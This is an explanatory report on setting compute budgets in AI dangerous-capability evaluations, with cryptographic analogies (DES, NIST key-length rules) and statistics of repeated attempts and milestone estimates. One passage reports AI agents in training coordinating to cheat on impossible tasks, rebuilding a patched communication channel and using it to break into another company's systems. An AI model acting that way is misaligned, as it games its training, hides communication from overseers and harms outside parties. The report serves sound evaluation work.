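# How dangerous-capability evaluations should treat tasks solvable only with unbounded computation

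## What the tests measure, and why the computing budget matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause severe harm. Testers give the system a task that stands in for part of a real attack, such as breaking into a practice computer network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and record whether it succeeds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a system is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. A system with no such inclination is still dangerous if it has the abilities and obeys a user who wants to shut down a hospital.

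According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated hacking, or carry out AI research without people. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a command line and a deliberately flawed system and has to find a string of text hidden inside it. A program then checks the string. Biology tests are harder to automate. For some, developers recruit novices to work through a simulated sequence of steps with or without the model's help, then compare the two groups' success rates.

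Developers test their own models because they know the design best and have the deepest access. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to take part. Governments now run tests too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Mythos Preview, a model supplied by its developer, Anthropic.

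### From a test result to a decision

Developers and regulators act on a score by comparing it with a capability threshold, a level of hazardous ability at which they require added safeguards. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most of them set such thresholds and check evaluation results against them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that testers should agree on the threshold while they are designing the test. Once the results are in, everyone with a stake in the release knows which interpretation suits them.

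OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one way to get from test scores to a decision about a model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing, such as attempts by human experts. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

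OpenAI applied this procedure to its model Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. The procedure may change because OpenAI is rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

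### Inference compute and the ways to spend it

Training a model takes a great deal of computation, and every later use of the model takes some too. Inference compute, which many researchers call test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained model on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes, each about three quarters of an English word. An inference budget is the limit testers set on inference compute, in tokens, money or time. A run is one attempt by a model at one task.

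The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues made a model keep reasoning when it tried to finish. A model with tools can also make more tool calls, where it runs a command, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next command. During a long run, the accumulated text eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier part of the record with the model's own summary so that the run could continue.

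Testers can also restart a task from scratch many times and keep any attempt that works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* contrasts this with a single long run, which gives the model room to explore and fix its mistakes. Separate attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

Finally, several agents can work at once. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, and agents in a group can divide up a task and share what they find. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a case of unintended coordination. Models in training at OpenAI were accidentally given impossible tasks, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws, but within days agents had rebuilt the communication channel, and they later used it while breaking into the systems of another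 AI company, Hugging Face.

More inference compute does not always help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that inference compute, used well, can let a smaller model outperform a larger one on hard reasoning problems, but that the gain depends on the task and on how the model searches and checks its work.

Choosing the budget is one part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and compute. Elicitation can change a result greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a standard cybersecurity test. After researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them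 when allowed several attempts.

The task itself doesn't determine the right budget, and a tester with more money could set a higher one. The published limits that McFadyen and colleagues collected range from 16,000 tokens for a test built on medical conversations to a million for a set of expert-level mathematics problems. In their own tests, they set limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, counting both what the model read and what it wrote.

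### Four kinds of difficulty

What a larger budget can achieve depends on why the task is hard.

Some tasks are impossible no matter how much computation is available, because the information needed is missing. Suppose someone burned a letter unread and no copy exists. A computer with enough time could print every possible letter of that length, including the right one, but nobody could tell which it was.

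A task can also be solvable in principle, meaning that some finite procedure would solve it, even though no actor on Earth could complete it. A lock with thirty dials of ten digits each has 10<sup>30</sup> settings, and trying them all in order is certain to open it. At a billion settings a second, the full search would take about 30 trillion years.

Other tasks can be done only by someone very rich. For example, if a wedding ring is thrown out by accident and ends up in the town landfill, most owners could not search thousands of tonnes of waste for it, but a billionaire could hire crews to do so.

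Some searches take very little effort. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, so a thief who tries one a second will open it in under three hours.

The bicycle lock, the landfill and the thirty-dial lock differ only in how much searching they take, and the amount of searching that is practical can change. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, abilities that were once prohibitively expensive may become widely affordable. Skill can also shorten the search. A locksmith who can feel the mechanism give way does not need to try every setting, and a model that spots a flaw in a program may replace an impractically long search with a short one. Neither cheaper computation nor greater skill can recover the burned letter.

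The same model can also pose very different risks depending on who is paying to run it. CSIS compares an actor's money, expertise, equipment and access to the rungs of a ladder leading to a harmful outcome. A state already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few, and AI supplies some of the missing ones.

### Success within a budget

Let P(m, t, b) be the probability that model m solves task t within budget b, with the prompts, the tools and the method of dividing the budget held fixed. It is a probability because models generate text partly at random, so two runs at the same task can end differently. Testers estimate it by running the model on the task repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, ran each model five times on every task under each set of conditions.

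A task t is **solvable in principle** if, for at least one model m, P(m, t, b) gets arbitrarily close to 1 once b is large enough. The definition puts no limit on b. The thirty-dial lock therefore qualifies, even for a weak model, because any model that can write and run a short program can try every setting. For the burned letter, P stays close to zero however large b becomes.

A task is **practically solvable** if P(m, t, B) ≥ p, where B is the most that a stated actor could afford and p is a stated probability. The claim has no definite meaning without values for both B and p. In an invented example, a model breaks into a test server with probability 0.02 on a budget of $100 and 0.6 on a budget of $50,000. If p is 0.5, the task is practically solvable for a criminal group with $50,000 to spend but not for a teenager with $100.

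One might assume that a group with $100,000 would do at least as well as the group with $50,000. That is guaranteed under two conditions. The first is that attempts accumulate: the run with the larger budget does everything that the smaller one would have done, and then carries on. The other is that success is recognised. There has to be a verifier, which is whatever tells the searcher that an attempt has succeeded, such as a program that runs or a door that opens. If both conditions hold, every success within the smaller budget is also a success within the larger one, and so

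P(m, t, b₂) ≥ P(m, t, b₁) whenever b₂ > b₁.

P may stay flat as the budget grows, but it cannot fall.

Without a verifier, the guarantee no longer holds. A model may reach the right answer, keep working, and replace it with a wrong one, and McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer runs hurt performance. Their own experiment included runs with and without a verifier. In the first set, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the second, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The same problem arises with separate attempts. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* cites work by Brown and colleagues in which generating more candidate solutions made it likelier that at least one was correct, but this helps only someone who can identify the correct one.

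Accumulating attempts can also fail. If a phone erases its contents after ten wrong codes, a searcher can't keep guessing, however much computation is left.

### Two opposite errors

A tester who sets the budget too low can miss a real hazard. If the run stops at a million tokens and a plausible attacker could pay for a hundred million, the model may fail because of the limit rather than a lack of ability. McFadyen and colleagues compare such a test to assessing a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI, which has measured how success rises with the budget, warns that decision-makers who rely on scores from low-budget tests can underestimate the risk. The developer may then release the model without the safeguards that its own threshold should have triggered.

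Barnett and Thiergart warn that although a success proves that a model has an ability, a failure does not prove that it lacks one, because better tools or further training might turn the failure into a success. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This is a good argument for raising the computing budget, but it doesn't establish where to stop.

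A tester who never stops makes the opposite error and credits the model with a hazard that nobody could produce. With an unlimited budget, any model that can write a short search program opens the thirty-dial lock, and a tester who counted that success would have to report the model as an expert safecracker. Weak and strong models would both cross the threshold, so it would no longer help anyone decide which models need safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart observe that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that humans can elicit. That excludes abilities that could be elicited only through a search no one can afford. (They do not extend this observation to AI systems acting on their own, which might use abilities that no tester had elicited.) OpenAI's framework also ties testing to a particular adversary, since its evaluations are meant to approximate what the attacker in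 its threat model could extract.

Crediting a model with too much capability also does harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. That may be justified if the hazard is real. But if the hazard exists only at a computing budget that no one will ever have, the checks delay defenders without hindering any attacker.

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to examine both high and low computing budgets, because high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors and low budgets about how accessible an ability is to everyone else. A developer still has to apply a threshold and decide whether to release the model. To determine which successes should count, someone has to settle whose budget should set b, how high p should be, and how far ahead to look when the price of a token keeps falling.

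## Encryption keys: breakable in principle, safe in practice

Long before anyone tested an AI system, cryptographers had to decide whose computing power to assume and how far ahead to look. Encryption turns a readable message into an unreadable one using a key, a secret number that the recipient also holds. Someone who tried every key could break most ciphers in use. A designer who calls such a cipher safe is therefore making a claim about how much computation an attacker can do and how long the secret has to last.

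### Secrecy against unlimited computation

One cipher, the one-time pad, is safe against any amount of computing. It moves each letter of a message along the alphabet by its own random number of places. The key is the list of shifts, which the sender uses only once. With shifts of 1, 2 and 3, CAT becomes DCW. An eavesdropper who intercepts DCW can try all 17,576 possible keys, but shifts of 0, 14 and 16 also turn DOG into DCW, and every other three-letter word has a key that does the same. As with the burned letter, the search produces every possible message and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

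*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Claude Shannon, 1949) says a cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper learns nothing from interception, so that each possible message is exactly as probable afterwards as before. Shannon proved that this requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. In practice, the key has to be as long as all the messages it protects combined, and the two parties have to exchange it secretly beforehand. Most users therefore choose a cipher with a short key and accept a weaker guarantee.

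The guarantee is weaker because a long message encrypted with a short key eventually has only one plausible reading. Shannon's example is the substitution cipher, where each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. Many readings are still plausible after 15 intercepted letters, but usually only one is after 50. From then on, the intercepted text serves as a verifier, since only the right key turns it into sensible English. The cipher is now solvable in principle, and only the work needed to solve it protects the message. Shannon distinguished "theoretical secrecy", which concerns an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, from "practical secrecy", which concerns the labour that a solution takes. Cryptographers now call these information-theoretic security and computational security.

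### Counting the work in bits

A cipher has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Each extra bit doubles the work. If nobody knows a better attack than trying every key, the security in bits equals the key's length. The table below gives the time needed to try every key at a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) keys a second. On average, a searcher finds the right key halfway through.

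| Bits of security | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 20 hours |
| 112 | 5.2 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> years |

Adding more machines barely helps with the keys at the bottom of the table. A million of them working together would still need about 10<sup>13</sup> years to break a 128-bit key, roughly 800 times the age of the universe.

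The number of keys is only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher, because there may be a faster attack than trying every key. The substitution cipher has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> keys, or 88 bits, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take 13 million years. Puzzle-solvers break it with a pencil because the most common letters in English are easy to spot. Anyone who can guess better than chance can also finish early. A claim of 128-bit security is therefore partly a claim that nobody has found a shortcut.

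### The dispute over DES

In the mid-1970s the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, for unclassified government data. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University thought the key was too short, and Diffie presented their case at an NBS workshop in August 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) describes the machine they proposed for finding keys. It would cost $20 million and have a million chips, each testing one key per microsecond, and it would find a key in 10 hours on average and 20 at most. Spread over the machine's use, the cost was about $5,000 per key, which implies that it would run continuously for four and a half years and find some 4,000 keys. Diffie and Hellman expected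 the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years. They published their argument in June 1977.

The workshop's engineers were much less optimistic about building such a machine. They put its cost at $72 million, thought nobody could finish it before 1990, and gave the project a 10 to 20% chance of success. One manufacturer's existing technology took 40 microseconds to test a key, and another's took 160. Faster chips were possible, but an engineer from Motorola expected them to cost closer to $100 each than $10. According to Meissner, high speed, high density, low power and low cost were each available, but not yet in a single component.

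The official summary concluded that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not operate before 1990. Much of the reassurance depended on requiring such a fast search. The same engineers had also estimated that a machine taking three months to try every key would cost $13.5 million and could be completed in 1982, with a 60% chance of success. The summary did not mention this machine, though a government that wanted one valuable secret could easily have waited three months.

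Participants also disagreed about the attacker. When someone asked Diffie whether anybody could build the machine secretly, he answered that he was more worried about the US National Security Agency, which already had the means. Another participant pointed out that some users would encrypt records for permanent storage, so the cipher also had to withstand future machines. A third said that technology was changing too quickly to project more than a few years ahead. The government adopted DES, with its 56-bit key, in 1977.

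The cost of an attack kept falling. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Four years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine in less than a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found the key in a public contest after 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. This was somewhat lucky, because at that speed it had covered only about a quarter of the keys, and a full search would have taken nine and a half days. But most of the money had gone on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, an account published by the chip company, so a second machine would have been cheaper.

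The previous record was 39 days, held by a network of tens of thousands of computers. Diffie thought the new machine was a much more serious threat because a spy agency or a company could hide a single machine in a back room. A huge public collaboration over the internet can't be concealed, so nobody can use one to read real secret messages.

The EFF machine was consistent with the workshop's forecast, since it appeared eight years after 1990 and could not finish a full search in a day. It was the first unclassified DES-cracking machine, though an intelligence agency may have had one earlier. The mistake was to keep relying on the forecast. According to a draft of the standard, DES would provide protection beyond the normal life of the equipment that used it, but by late 1997 it was still in 466 American and 281 foreign products. Diffie (1998) expected people to keep using it for decades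 because they had invested so much in DES equipment.

### Why success in principle cannot count

Both sides in the DES dispute argued about how much a key search would cost, how long it would take and when it would become feasible. Diffie and Hellman recommended keys of 128 to 256 bits, which they considered beyond any foreseeable exhaustive search. An evaluator who counted success in principle could not have made that recommendation, because trying every key would eventually break a 256-bit cipher too.

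The same difficulty arises beyond encryption. If a program can check the answer to a task, and the answer has a maximum length, a simple loop will solve the task by trying every possible answer until one is right. This works for finding the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise. It also works for finding a program that breaks into a practice server, provided that the tester restores the server after every failed attempt. With no limit on the inference budget, weak and strong models alike would pass all of these tests.

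In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a more sophisticated version, now known as universal search. It runs every possible program side by side and checks their outputs, rather than trying answers directly. Each additional bit of length halves a program's share of the computing time. If the fastest program for a task is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, it gets roughly one part in 2<sup>1000</sup> of the time, so universal search takes about 2<sup>1000</sup> times as long as that program would take by itself.

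That factor is enormous, but it stays the same however big the problem gets. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare methods, and by that standard universal search is as fast as the best possible program for every task whose answers a program can check. An evaluation that used this standard would rank a model that copied Levin's method from a textbook as highly as the world's best hacker. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much computation an attack would take, including constant factors.

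The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument about machine intelligence in his 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity". In principle, a machine could pass as human in a conversation of limited length by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation, because the table would be finite. But the table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe. For Aaronson, the interesting question is whether a machine can converse using a feasible amount of time and memory, and showing that it's possible in principle doesn't answer that.

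These arguments rule out an unlimited budget, but they don't justify dismissing a success that cost $50,000, or even $20 million, if some plausible attacker has the money.

### When an infeasible attack needs a review date

A tester who records an infeasible attack only as "failed" loses information that may matter if the attack later becomes feasible. When NIST revised its guidance on key lengths in 2019, it gave three reasons why a safe cipher can become unsafe: new methods of attack, faster conventional computers, and the possible arrival of quantum computers, which can solve certain problems far faster.

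Conventional computers improve gradually enough to allow a rough forecast. At the 1976 workshop, Henry McDonald of Bell Telephone Laboratories assumed a tenfold improvement every four years. At that rate, in 19 years a search of 56-bit keys would be as easy as a search of 40-bit keys is now. It would take 87 years for a search of 128-bit keys to become as easy as a search of 56-bit keys is now. Hardware improvement alone is therefore little reason to review the 128-bit result soon, but a result near the limit of what someone can afford needs to be reviewed within a few years, or sooner where the price of AI work is falling faster than McDonald assumed.

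New methods are harder to plan for because they can arrive suddenly and remove most of the computation needed to break a key at once. For example, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the common forms of public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and a matching one stays secret. Nobody has built such a computer, but *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the vulnerable cryptography.

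NIST will "deprecate" quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). While a method is deprecated, data owners may keep using it but must assess the risk. The most sensitive US federal systems have to move earlier, by the end of 2030 for the methods that set up shared keys and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures.

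Longer keys do not get extra time under this plan. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main vulnerable families, at every approved key size. By contrast, MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST expects approved ciphers that use the same key at both ends, as DES did, to remain adequate if they have at least 128 bits of security.

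NIST is also raising the minimum strength against conventional computers. Its draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) discusses moving from 112 bits of security to 128. *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions* (Archer, 2024) dates the change to 31 December 2030. In May 2026 NIST was still reviewing the final version internally.

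There are reasons to retire 112-bit strength in 2030, even though a 112-bit search would take 160 trillion years at the speed in the table. Past changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years, as Help Net Security notes. An attacker can also copy encrypted data now and keep it until better methods arrive, when medical records and state secrets may still be sensitive.

Testers of AI systems could keep a similar record for an attack that is currently infeasible. It would name the best known method, its estimated cost, the richest attacker considered, and the date or discovery that should prompt a new estimate. Until then, the attack would not count towards a capability threshold. Most attacks that a model can't complete today do no harm today, unlike intercepting a message that someone will decrypt in 2040. The main exception is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up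 the trained model. The developer can't take them back when computation becomes cheaper, so it has to look further ahead before release.

### Grading a correct program that will never finish

Suppose a tester gives a model a short text and its encrypted version, and asks for the 128-bit key. The model writes a program that encrypts the text under one key after another until the result matches, then confirms the key on a second pair of texts. The program is correct, but if the tester runs it for a day at a trillion keys a second, the chance that it finds the key is about one in 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

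The model should get credit for knowing the method, but not for breaking the encryption. Knowing the method is also very weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because NBS printed the same procedure as a flowchart in 1976 and no attacker has the computing power to carry it out. A tester who marked the answer as a success would be falsely reporting that the model can break modern encryption.

A plan is stronger evidence when someone could pay to finish it. Diffie and Hellman had no machine in 1976 either, but their design was a good reason to think that a large government could read messages encrypted with DES. Carrying out the plan required only money and engineering, and a superpower could afford even the sceptical estimate of $72 million. If testers give credit for a plan, they should also record what it would cost to complete and who could pay.

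Testers can quickly check that the plan works by shortening the key. With a 30-bit key, a program that tests a million keys a second finishes within 18 minutes. If it returns the right key, the testers know that the code works and can calculate how long a longer key would take by doubling the time for each extra bit. Few hazardous tasks scale so predictably, and for most of them, success on an easier version would be weaker evidence.

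Now suppose the model returns the correct 128-bit key within a minute. It cannot have tried every key, so the testers have to find out what it did. It may have exploited the fact that the encryption software derived the key from the time of day in seconds, which leaves only 86,400 possibilities. That would be a serious finding, because the same method would work on any product with the same flaw. Or it may have found the key in a file the testers left on the machine by accident, in which case an attacker could do the same only against a target who had made the same mistake.

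## Success rates near zero: what repeated attempts can reach

Testers can calculate a model's odds of guessing a 128-bit key from the key's length, but for most hazardous tasks they have to run the model and count its successes. A model that fails every test run might have a success rate of one in a thousand, one in a trillion, or zero. An attacker who can pay for 10,000 runs would almost certainly succeed at the first rate and almost certainly fail at the second.

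### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another. The model fails a single run with probability 1 − p, and it fails k runs in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success in k runs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

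If the chance of success on each run, p, is one in a thousand, ten runs give a 1% chance of at least one success, 693 runs give an even chance, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance. For any small p, an even chance takes roughly 0.69/p runs (0.69 is ln 2), and the first success takes 1/p runs on average. An attacker's average cost for one success is therefore the price of one run divided by p. A low success rate is comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, since both can be converted into a cost that a given actor may or may not be able to afford.

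Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. The obvious way to estimate it is to put the observed success rate into the formula above, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this consistently gives too low a figure. The standard estimator, which they introduced, avoids the problem. The tester makes n runs, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates

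pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n would all be failures. For example, if one run in ten succeeded, half of all possible groups of five runs would include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The obvious method would give 41%.

This estimator has two limits that matter for hazardous tasks. It can't estimate the chance of success over more than the n attempts the tester ran, and if none of those attempts succeeded, it returns zero for every k.

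### When runs are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong if every run depends on the same hidden fact. Suppose a model knows only one attack, which works on the 1% of servers that lack a certain update. Across many servers it succeeds 1% of the time, so the formula predicts almost certain success within 1,000 runs. But if all 1,000 runs target one updated server, all will fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version in which a single hidden coin toss decides every attempt in a campaign.

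Runs can also influence each other. An attacker who studies a failed run and rewrites the instructions may raise p for the next one, and then the formula understates the danger. It overstates the danger if a defender notices the early attempts and fixes the flaw. Testers can make runs independent by restoring everything to its original state each time, but the results then leave out both the attacker's learning and the defender's response.

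### Ten thousand attempts at every problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took the title of *Large Language Monkeys* from the idea that monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually type any given text. The researchers point out that the same is true of a language model that gives every possible text some chance, however small. They set out to measure what a feasible number of attempts could do.

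Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems: two of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming (CodeContests), and one of real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). For most of these, each model made 10,000 separate attempts at every problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt was a long run with tools for navigating and editing code, the limit was 250. They calculated coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. For the software problems, automatic tests served as the verifier.

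The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the coverage calculated as if all the problems in a set had been equally hard for the model.

| Model and problems | One attempt | Many attempts | If all equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | about 86% |
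| Pythia-160M on MATH (word problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | nearly 100% |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) | 0% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. On SWE-bench Lite, the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43% of the issues. DeepSeek's model scored well below that with one attempt per issue and well above it with many. About 11% of the issues had unreliable tests, which can pass or fail the same solution on different runs, but leaving those issues out gave similar results.

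The extra attempts were also cheap, at $0.0072 each, or $1.80 per issue for 250 attempts. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the set for a total of $10.80, while GPT-4o solved 24% with one attempt per issue for $39. If these had been hacking tasks, a tester who gave each model one attempt would have ranked GPT-4o as more dangerous, even though an attacker with $39 to spend would have solved more of them with DeepSeek's model.

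Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often described how coverage, c, rose with the number of attempts:

c ≈ exp(ak<sup>b</sup>),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. Both are negative, so coverage climbs towards 100% ever more slowly. For example, a curve of this form drawn through DeepSeek's two results would reach about 70% at 2,500 attempts and 80% at 25,000. That is only an illustration, since two points can't show whether the curve fits. Brown and colleagues found that some of their own curves fitted poorly, particularly on the formal proofs.

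*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why this climb is so slow. If p is fixed for a given problem, the chance of failing every attempt should shrink exponentially, much faster than the fitted curve allows. The paper reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems, along with another group's data on attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. Each problem did follow 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The average rose slowly because a small share of the problems had extremely low values of p, and the model kept failing them long after it had solved the others. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed, so no such hard cases remained and its average rose faster than the usual curve.

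This explains the gap between the last two columns of the table. Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the programming problems at least once and failed all 10,000 attempts at each of the others. A tester who applied the formula to the model's average success rate of 0.02% would have expected it to solve 86% of the problems, twelve times the true figure.

A success-by-budget curve averaged over a set of tasks may rise slowly even when the curve for each task is steep. If a task has probability p of success per run, 0.1/p runs give about a 10% chance of at least one success and 3/p runs give 95%, so a thirtyfold increase in budget makes an unlikely success nearly certain. A gentle average slope is therefore little reassurance if only one task in the set would be catastrophic in the real world.

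*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar slow rise from a mathematical model of reasoning as a search through a network of skills. In this model, accuracy can increase in proportion to the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested forecasting the average by estimating how p varies from problem to problem and calculating the curve from that, rather than extending the curve directly. On artificial data, where they knew the right answer, this cut the error in the curve's estimated steepness by a factor of about ten. It matched the accuracy of the older method with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the inference compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to predict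 pass@k for more attempts than anyone has made. Such forecasts depend on an assumption about the problems that no attempt has solved, because the data can't show whether their success rate is one in a million or zero. For instance, the Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems, so their results can't show how many more attempts they would need, or whether any number would be enough.

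### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails all 100 runs, its success rate p could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. A model with p = 0.03 would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. More generally, after n runs with no successes, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n.

The table below shows what the highest success rate consistent with each record would mean for an attacker who can make 10,000 runs.

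| Failures in a row | p could still be as high as | Attacker's chance with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the true success rate may be much lower. But a tester can use the failures as evidence of safety only if the worst case is acceptable. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs nearly 60 times as many failures as the attacker has runs. By that standard, 100 failures are enough only if the attacker gets a single run. McFadyen and colleagues made five runs per task under each set of conditions. If all five fail, the true success rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, at the same confidence level.

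The tester therefore has to spend far more than the attacker, which is possible when a run costs less than a cent but not when it costs thousands of dollars. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate very low success rates with far fewer runs.

### Breaking a task into milestones

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided long tasks into milestones that the model had to pass in order. They started the model at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones and estimated its chance of passing. Then they multiplied the estimates. A model with a 1 in 20 chance at each of four milestones would complete the whole task about once in 160,000 runs. Testers could hardly measure such a low rate directly, but they could measure a 1 in 20 chance with a few hundred runs at each milestone.

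Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues write that two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in one of these tasks, "Implement paper". From those 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, there was a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. Without milestones, a tester would need about 10,000 failures of the whole task to reach a similar bound.

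Such a low figure holds only if there is no other way to complete the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure directly with 100 full runs each. When they counted a run as successful only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the measured success rate was outside the method's margin of error for just one task.

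When Højmark and colleagues looked only at the final answer, as an attacker would, the method underestimated the success rate, and for seven of the ten tasks the measured rate fell outside the margin of error. On one task, a scavenger hunt through a series of folders, the estimated success rate was 39%, but the model found the final answer in 79% of runs. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, and they expect the error to be larger for realistic work such as debugging a big program, where there are many valid places to start.

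Even if there is only one route, the bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to a single run, and an attacker may make many. From the 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an attacker could make with the chance of ever finishing still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only ten if the attacker keeps the milestones already passed.

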